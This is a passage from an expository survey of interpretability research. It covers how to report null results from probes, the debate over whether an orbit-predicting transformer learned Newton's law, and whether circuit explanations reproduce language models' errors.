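The sparsity penalty may explain why pawn concepts did badly. A side starts with eight pawns, and a probe that can use few activations has trouble tracking something spread across so many squares. One of the study's results supports this. The probes could predict each player's piece count from the raw board, but McGrath and colleagues found that the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. That difference is a sum over the squares of the board, so a linear probe free to use every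 input could have computed it exactly. The sparse probe therefore missed information that was present in the raw board.

Other low scores may come from the definition of the concept. "Threats" scored relatively low, while two specific threats, capturing the queen and giving checkmate, scored high. The network evidently represents threats, but may evaluate them differently from Stockfish, the engine that supplied the definition. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation shows such a disagreement more clearly. It did well overall, but among the positions with its most extreme errors, Black's queen could be taken in all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish extends its search through exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation formula need not account for a capture that is about to happen, whereas AlphaZero's network probably has to.

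The results also depended on which layer the researchers searched. Probes could detect Stockfish's "imbalance" concept, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, in AlphaZero's early layers but not in its last one. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing when the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from a handful of concepts. Together, these results suggest that imbalance plays no direct part in the final evaluation. They do not show that the network lacks the concept, which a search of the last layer alone would have missed.

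The list of concepts came from people, so it could not reveal what else the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into components without using labels, but left most components in the later layers unexplained. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games and taught some of them to four top grandmasters. It too looked only for sparse, linear concepts, so it may also have missed widely spread ones.

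### What a credible null result should report

A researcher who reports that a concept is missing should say which methods failed to find it. For the pawn concepts, these should include a linear probe without the sparsity penalty and a nonlinear probe, both tried at several layers. A search with dictionaries should use more than one design and more than one training run. A sparse probe and a TopK dictionary fail for different reasons, so a concept is more likely to be absent if neither finds it.

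The report should also include a positive control, which is a similar concept that the model is known to have and that the same search must find. The control needs to resemble the target in frequency, strength and spread. AlphaZero's high score for capturing the queen is little evidence that the probes could find a pawn concept. The difference in pawn counts would be a fair test.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a failed control for a test of how much a direction in a language model's activations overlaps with a small set of directions that carry moral content. At the token just before the model's answer, directions known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, but random directions could score as high as 0.557. A low score for another direction, such as the one for refusing a request, would therefore not have been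 evidence that it lacked moral content. The activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so three moral directions overlap substantially with almost any direction. The control worked better at the tokens of the request. This example comes from a single research programme, but the check is easy to repeat.

A control can also show that a test is more sensitive in some parts of a model than in others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether dictionary features affect a small language model's predictions of particular words. As a control, the researchers removed the direction that most directly influences each word's score. The test detected the effect of this removal for all 110 features checked at layer 8, but for only 79% of 94 at layer 4. A null result at layer 4 is therefore weaker evidence that a feature has no effect. The researchers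 could not test another 191 features, and for 141 of them the word never appeared in the test data. Of the 191, 118 shared one word fragment, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and nowhere in the test set. If the researchers had counted these features as null results, they would have treated a lack of data as evidence of no effect.

Finally, the report should state the smallest effect the search could have detected. With 30,000 balanced test positions, as in the AlphaZero study, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a probe whose true accuracy is 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With 100 positions, the true accuracy would have to be about 62% for the same chance of detection. Chance errors in testing are therefore unlikely to explain AlphaZero's near-zero scores, though the sparsity penalty still could.

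A study with a positive control still needs this calculation, because the control's effect may be much larger than the one in question. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, the controls passed and the main result was null, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

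Researchers can avoid this mistake by planting effects of several sizes and recording which ones the search finds. *Excess Separability* (2026) did this with a probe meant to detect whether a language model had seen a test's questions during training. In two simulations, the probe found a planted effect of size 1.5 in 86% and 78% of runs, and one of size 3 in every run. It was unreliable for effects smaller than about 1, so a null result from this probe is only weak evidence against effects that small.

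## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Researchers use probes and dictionaries to look for a concept in a network's activations. They can also look for it in how the network learns, by giving it a new task that is easy with the concept and hard without it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this on a network that predicts planets' positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict forces, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Two other teams have since re-examined the experiment and disagree about whether the network lacked the law.

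### A network trained on orbits

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where the planets would be, but it did not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained it with a force between the sun and each planet, which depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

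F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applies to many problems besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn something like the law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters on these 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems reached an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for. A high R² alone could mislead here, because a planet moves little in a week and its last position is already a good guess. But the transformer's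 average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing the last position one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe, though unlike other probes it does not read activations. It starts from a theory of which properties of each input matter, and they call these properties the input's state. For an orbit under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

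The method is easiest to follow in a simpler case they also tested, in which something moves along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports Vafa's comparison of this case to a frog that moves along a row of lily pads, calling out "right", "left" or "stay". The network receives only the calls. The state is the pad where the frog ends up, and many different sequences of calls lead to the same pad.

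1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it a little further) to predict the label, using 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the label that the network now predicts for each of a set of new sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the predictions:

respecting state = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

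distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

Suppose the frog starts on pad 1 and there are four new sequences. A ("right") and B ("right, right, left") both end on pad 2, and C ("right, right") and D ("right, stay, right") both end on pad 3. There are four rounds of fine-tuning, one for each possible pair of labels for the two pads. A network that generalises by pad always gives A and B the same label, and does the same for C and D, so its first score is 1. It gives sequences that end on different pads the same label only in the two rounds where the pads share a label, so its second score is 0.5.

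If the network's prediction instead depends only on the last call, A, C and D always get the same label because they end in "right", while B can get a different one because it ends in "left". Across all four combinations of these two labels, A and B match half the time, so the first score falls to 0.75. A always matches C and D, and B matches them half the time, so the second score falls to 0.25.

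Both scores are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The states of orbits differ by degree, so the test must be graded too. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a small model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. It also did badly in an easier version with only two bodies per system, where it had to complete orbits it had partly seen in fine-tuning.

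### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the transformer had learned the concept of force. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, but an oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states did well with the same amount of data.

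They next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. For each of five samples of its predictions, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the numbers.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
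| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas omit distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. The table is good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they follow five other laws. All five samples were random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample.

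The oracle is a useful control because it shows that the data are sufficient and that the search for a formula works. It does not show that fine-tuning would reveal Newton's law in a network that had it, and a side experiment in the same study gives some reason to doubt that it would. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet along an orbit and the force at ten of those positions, without identifying the force values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor, although all three could have stated Newton's law if asked. This test was much smaller and involved no fine-tuning, but it shows that a model able to state a law can still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

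### Boards and legal moves in Othello

The same study applied the probe to five kinds of network trained on 20 million games of Othello. After training, each network's preferred move was legal more than 99% of the time. In Othello, the state is the whole board. The test used only openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, so a network could not do well just by checking which moves had occurred.

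The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with random weights, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not made the first transformer generalise according to the state of the board. In the other four kinds of network, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

The networks may have grouped boards by their legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The other networks showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Such a grouping is plausible for a network originally trained only to predict the next move.

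Such networks may still encode the board. Linear probes recovered the board from OthelloGPT, a smaller transformer trained on the same kind of data, once researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes are over 99% accurate and that editing the activations along their directions changes the network's moves, so OthelloGPT both encodes the board and uses it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can also tell legal moves from illegal ones in OthelloGPT, so a network can encode both the board and the legal moves. Fine-tuning such a network on 100 examples may fit the random labels to the legal moves, or to the order of play, and the scores would then be low even though the network encodes the board.

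Training on Othello also helped with some new tasks that depend on the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The low scores on the inductive bias probe are thus evidence about how the networks generalise from very few examples. This is closest to the third sense of lacking a concept, which is being unable to use it for new tasks.

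### Inside the orbit network

To find out why the orbit network had failed, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) examined the trained weights that Vafa's team had released. They suspected that the 7,000 bins were the cause. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. The design doesn't encode the fact that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn this from the data.

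The model had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues looked for the directions in the embeddings that best matched the true x and y coordinates, and the fit had an R² of about 0.86 for both. When they projected the points of a circular orbit onto these directions, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant, instead of a circle. They call this a deal breaker, because a network without an accurate map of space cannot work out the distance that Newton's law requires.

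The result is not decisive, because the embeddings are only the network's first step. Each bin still has its own embedding, so later layers could build a better map. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might also be stored in a nonlinear form. Their finding is a good explanation of why Newton's law would have been hard for this network to learn, but they did not look for forces in its later layers.

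Small experiments on simple waves support the explanation. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which removes the need to learn a map. At first, when these networks continued an orbit from their own predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding a little noise to the past positions during training made the networks robust to such errors, and they then predicted better than the networks that used bins.

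Even so, the models did not become Newtonian until the researchers limited how many past positions they could use. Newton's law needs only the two most recent positions to give the next one, but a network with a long record can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. Linear probes gave clearly different results for long and short records. The scores below are the highest R² the probes reached in any layer.

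| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Networks with intermediate limits fell in between. Those given more of the past also predicted more accurately over long stretches, so training for accuracy does not favor Newton's approach over Kepler's. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that training a transformer to predict the next token does not in itself encourage it to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules.

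A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret, though. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input allows:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data, but the share of the available information it recovered rose from 78% to 82%, because the data had become less informative. In Liu's experiment, every planet orbits the same star, so the current position alone determines the force and the ceiling for force is 1. Liu and colleagues do not report a floor. The probes show that limiting the record made force easier to read and the ellipse harder to read. They do not show that either network lacked the other's concept. Nobody edited the activations, so the probes also do not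 show which quantities the networks use.

### Stored but hard to reach

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it could destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it did. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of predicting the force on a planet, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

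| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mainly altered the deeper layers. Afterwards, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass.

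This is a strong objection to using the force test as evidence that force is not decodable. If the force could be decoded from a network's activations until fine-tuning disrupted them, bad predictions after fine-tuning reveal little about what the activations encoded before. Vafa's result still holds as a finding about transfer, because the network did not use whatever information about the force it had.

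However, a readable force is weak evidence of Newton's law. Anyone can estimate a planet's acceleration from three successive positions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, recorded a short time Δt apart:

acceleration ≈ (p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁) / Δt²

The force is this acceleration times the planet's mass. A network that accurately predicts the next position therefore has most of what a linear probe needs to recover the force, however it makes the prediction. Internò and colleagues themselves prove something similar. Under their assumptions, a small prediction error guarantees that a linear probe can recover changes in a physical quantity, as long as the quantity's dependence on position is not too curved. This would apply to a network that follows ellipses as much as to one that calculates forces, and Liu's ellipse-fitting network did reach about 0.9 for force.

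The formulas that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe are also only partly Newtonian. Their preferred formula has a 1/r² term plus a leftover term made of sines. The simplest, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance.

Reading every relevant quantity perfectly from a network would still not show what rule the network applies to them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They gave the controller's internal model the exact state but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes could still read the state perfectly, but the controller got worse at balancing the pole.

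Two experiments would help settle whether a network that predicts orbits lacks Newton's law. In the first, researchers would alter the distance encoded in the network's activations and check whether the predicted path bends as the law requires. In the second, a proper positive control, they would apply Vafa's fine-tuning to Liu's two-position network. If that network also produced nonsensical formulas, the force test could not detect Newton's law even in the network where the evidence for it is strongest.

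### Kepler's ellipses as a rival explanation

Kepler predicted orbits without any concept of gravitational force, so a network's success at predicting them doesn't show that it has learned Newton's law. Success is normally a reason to think that a network has the relevant concept. If Newton's law were the only way to predict orbits, an R² above 0.9999 would almost prove that the network had learned it, and the failed transfer would suggest only that the law was hard to access.

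Under Bayes' rule, a known rival explanation lowers the prior probability that the model has the concept. Suppose the fine-tuning test has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Someone who was 90% sure that the model had learned the law before a null result should still be 83% sure afterwards. Someone who started at 50%, because ellipses would explain the predictions equally well, should drop to 34%. These starting points are illustrative, but the choice between them matters more here than refining the test.

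A rival account also gives researchers something specific to look for, in this case an ellipse encoded in the network. If they find one, change its shape in the activations, and see the predicted positions move onto the new ellipse, they have an explanation of the network's success that does not involve Newton's law. The two accounts also imply different behavior in new situations. A second heavy star would pull a planet off any single ellipse. A network that calculated forces might adapt to this after a little retraining, but one that predicted positions by continuing an ellipse would have to learn a new method.

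The idea that the original network used Kepler's method is still a guess. Liu and colleagues found ellipses only in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates and a single star mass. The original network used binned coordinates, stars of many masses and a much longer record, and it may have used neither Kepler's method nor Newton's. Vafa and colleagues suspect it used a collection of rules of thumb, which would be harder to test for because nobody has written the rules down.

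## Whether circuit explanations account for a model's errors

A model can have every concept a task needs and still do the task badly. To find out why, a researcher might study the circuit proposed as the model's mechanism for that task. Most published circuits explain how a model gets a task right, and researchers have only recently begun to check whether they also explain its mistakes.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

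In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

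GPT-2 small is a transformer with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution with what it would have been for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads that works in three steps:

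1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use this to steer the final group of heads away from "John".
3. The final group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To check a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and see whether the rest still does the task. Setting the other heads to zero is crude, because later parts of the network may rely on their usual values. Mean ablation instead replaces each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one such sentence. The usual score is

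F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

where m is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one. The subscripts stand for the circuit (C), the full model (M) and the model with everything ablated (∅). Researchers call F "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the circuit does the task as well as the model on average.

The score assumes that the model can do the task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, advise choosing tasks that the model can solve, because otherwise there may be no behaviour to locate. They left social reasoning out of their study because language models are generally poor at it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, likewise consider circuits meaningful only for behaviour that a model shows reliably. This is sensible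 for explaining success, but it means that the published circuits cover tasks that models do well. Evaluations of failure do cover errors, but according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), they mostly sort them by visible symptoms, such as an invalid format, and rarely look for the cause inside the model.

### Matching the model's wrong answers

Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). They compared the circuit's choice on each prompt with the model's choice, whether or not the model was right, and calculated two scores. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

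GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table shows the results under mean ablation for the 26-head circuit and for circuits found by three automated methods.

| Circuit | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

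Random guessing between the two names would reproduce half the model's errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they tended to give the right name where the model gave the wrong one. This happened even though the automated methods were designed to match the model's output probabilities on every example, including those it got wrong.

GPT-2 makes so few errors on this task that high average agreement can hide a circuit's failure to account for them. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A program that always gave the right name would explain nothing about GPT-2, yet it would agree with the model on 99.1%.

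Some of the gap could arise because models often make mistakes by narrow margins, where a small difference between the circuit and the model can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by almost the same margin. In these pairs, the 26-head circuit still matched the model on 94.9% of right answers, compared with 14.8% of errors. For EAP-IG, the gap narrowed but remained, at 81.9% against 42.4%.

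On science exam questions, close calls explained much more of the gap between right answers and errors. One circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers overall, but only 46.7% of the close ones. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it was no worse at errors than at comparable right answers. In Gemma-2 2B, on an easier set of questions, circuits with 5% to 20% of the connections still reproduced errors less often than comparable right answers, by 15 to 21 percentage points.

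A shortage of errors in the examples used to find circuits may not fully explain why the methods miss them. Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the examples wrong in the harder set used to find its circuits, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its errors. In GPT-2, giving errors half the total weight in the ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

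One circuit, the EAP-IG circuit for naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation, reproduced a slightly larger share of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its right answers (65.6%). A small gap between these shares can also mean that a circuit reproduces both poorly. For the circuit that researchers had found by hand for this task, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

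### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the 26-head circuit, each a single head at one position in the text, to find out what the circuit had left out. They selected 63 that together reproduced many more of the model's errors while losing few right answers. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

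Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost 106 right answers. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement only to between 17% and 41%. Pushing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, with the same loss of right answers. The selected heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong, rather than only making the circuit less accurate overall. On another 5,200 prompts, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 the researchers had meant to allow.

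They also traced how some of the errors arise. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. GPT-2 small answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The restored heads pass on information about the object, which disturbs the heads that should steer the model away from the repeated name. When they replaced this information with what the word "snack" would have supplied, the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the substitution with the output of the steering heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They do not know which property of the object matters.

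GPT-2 small seems to have the means to choose the right name in these sentences. With everything else averaged out, the 26 heads give the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the whole model gets wrong. Something outside the circuit overrides them, much as a preference for safe play overrode winning moves in Leela Chess Zero. An engineer with only the original circuit would see a working mechanism and no reason for the mistake. The larger circuit shows some reasons, but it has more than three times as many parts and still misses a quarter of the errors.

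### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Language models sometimes know both facts but fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected such failures from six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

They looked for the intermediate answer with Patchscopes, a method that moves an activation into a different prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. In 41% to 78% of failures, depending on the model, they could read the intermediate answer at the end of the first part of the question (the word "Imagine" in the example). The range for successes was similar, at 46% to 75%.

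Biran and colleagues suspected that the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. In 32% to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such choices, so some of these successes may be luck. The evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

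In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of these failures. Sometimes the model fails on one question but uses the same intermediate answer successfully in another. In other cases, it never uses that intermediate answer successfully in a two-step question. The table shows how often the researchers could read the intermediate answer in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Result | End of the first part | End of the question |
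|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Failure, but success with the same intermediate answer elsewhere | 75.2% | 59.8% |
| Failure, and no success with it elsewhere | 48.7% | 17.7% |

The model performs the second step at the end of the question. In the failures in the last row, it often finds the intermediate answer but rarely moves it to that position. Copying the activation there from the first position usually repaired these failures better than back-patching did. Back-patching worked better for the failures in the middle row, which suggests that the intermediate answer reaches the end of the question but is too weak to trigger the second step.

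Luck would not easily explain why each kind of failure responds to a different repair. Yao and colleagues also showed that the model uses the intermediate answers they had found. For example, in a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, they replaced the intermediate answer "France" with "China" at the last position. The final answer changed to match the replacement in 85% of such tests.

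Other researchers have reached different diagnoses. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work by Yu and colleagues in which the intermediate answer was too strong and outweighed the final one. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models work through longer questions step by step. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later, so it can fail at either stage. Readings from such early layers are noisy, and the order was not reversed for two-step questions. The step-by-step diagnosis may therefore be right only for short questions.

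### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. The researchers found an unexpected mechanism behind the right answers and then asked why it sometimes fails. They looked for circuits using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance on such prompts.

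About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers did most of the computation, and 91% of these followed a rule that a person could state. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. The right answer gets the highest score because many small increases add up on it. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

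Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Like Kepler's ellipses, the heuristics would explain a model's success without the more general method. But the evidence covers only the method used on prompts the model solves, so it does not show that the model lacks an algorithm it could use on other prompts. Looking at one neuron at a time could also make an algorithm look like a collection of separate rules. Another team had found wave-like features that help models add, but Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as only part of the mechanism.

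Their explanation of the errors is much less complete. They compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones to see whether the model had too few rules for some prompts, but found that the wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average. On the prompts the model got wrong, the rules did push slightly less towards the correct number. This finding nearly restates that the model chose a different number, and it doesn't explain why the push was weaker.

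A 2025 study by Bertolazzi and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models often accept a wrong solution because they check whether its numbers agree with each other, not whether the calculation is correct. Rai and colleagues found circuits for several versions of addition in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each one on another version. In three of five pairs, both circuits worked on both versions, and in the other two, only one circuit did. So the mechanism for addition seems fairly stable across wordings, at least in this model.

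The 2024 result may not hold for models that tokenize numbers differently. Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into individual digits. The result also concerns answers given in a single step, so it provides little evidence about current models that write out their working.

### A failed route and a missing route

When a researcher locates a failure in a model, it may mean that one of the model's mechanisms for computing the answer broke down or that the model has no such mechanism, and these two conclusions need different evidence.

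One successful repair can support the first claim, provided that it adds nothing the model lacked. Back-patching and copying across positions meet this condition because they use only activations that the model produced on the same question. Repairs that remove part of the model can also support the claim. *RESCUE* (2026) searched for small circuits whose removal corrects recurring errors in maths word problems. For one error pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing the circuit raised accuracy to 95%, while accuracy was 0% for each of ten random circuits that went through the same tuning. This comparison matters because tuning which parts to remove is a kind of training and could have taught the model the answer. In longer chains of written reasoning, *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) attributes errors to competition between internal mechanisms, and correcting this competition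 raised accuracy by 6.8% on average across seven tasks.

The second claim covers every route, including those nobody has found. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that normally do not copy the right name to the output but do so when the usual heads are switched off. Someone who studied only the intact model could have missed this backup. A circuit can also depend on the wording of the task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of circuits for different versions of the same task, across four tasks and three models. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 pairs. If the circuit for one version fails, the model may still have another that works.

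The best evidence for a missing route comes from small transformers that researchers trained themselves. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer model a set of invented facts, along with two-step questions that used only some of them. The model learned all the facts, but it could not use a fact as the second step of a question unless it had seen that fact in the same position during training. Its accuracy on questions that required this stayed near chance however long the training went on.

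The lower layers still found the intermediate answer, but the upper layers had not been trained to use it. For single facts, the lower layers looked up the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on. The researchers then retrained just the upper layers on the single facts, presented in the form that the lower layers produce. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially, although this training included no two-step questions. This suggests that the model had both facts but lacked a connection between them.

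Even here, retraining might have strengthened a weak route that already existed. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that, before retraining, no edit using the model's own activations could produce the right answers. They would also need to show that the same edits work in a similar model that has the route.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a route missing from one model may still be possible in its design, and that proving what a design could do doesn't show what a particular model has learned. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Only the largest showed signs of doing better than guessing, and this advantage mostly vanished when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Larger models with more training may do better. The test also required an immediate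 answer. A model that first writes down who was born in the same year splits the problem into two one-step questions, and may answer correctly without any internal route between them.

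## Explanations that convince without being faithful

Researchers can run a circuit and see whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. Most people who read explanations can't check them this way. They see a highlighted picture or a paragraph of reasons and decide whether it makes sense. An explanation that makes sense may still include a concept the model lacks, or leave out something the model uses.

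### Explanations of random networks

An explanation method should give different results for a network that has learned something and one that has learned nothing. The theorem on attribution allows misleading scores in the worst case, and in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found an example in practice. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, and some attribution maps still looked plausible. A map can look plausible just because it follows the outline of a dog, which is in the picture whatever the network has learned.

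*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem affects most of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects reports of probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that produced plausible explanations of random networks.

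A method whose false alarm rate is as high as its sensitivity is as uninformative about absence as it is about presence.

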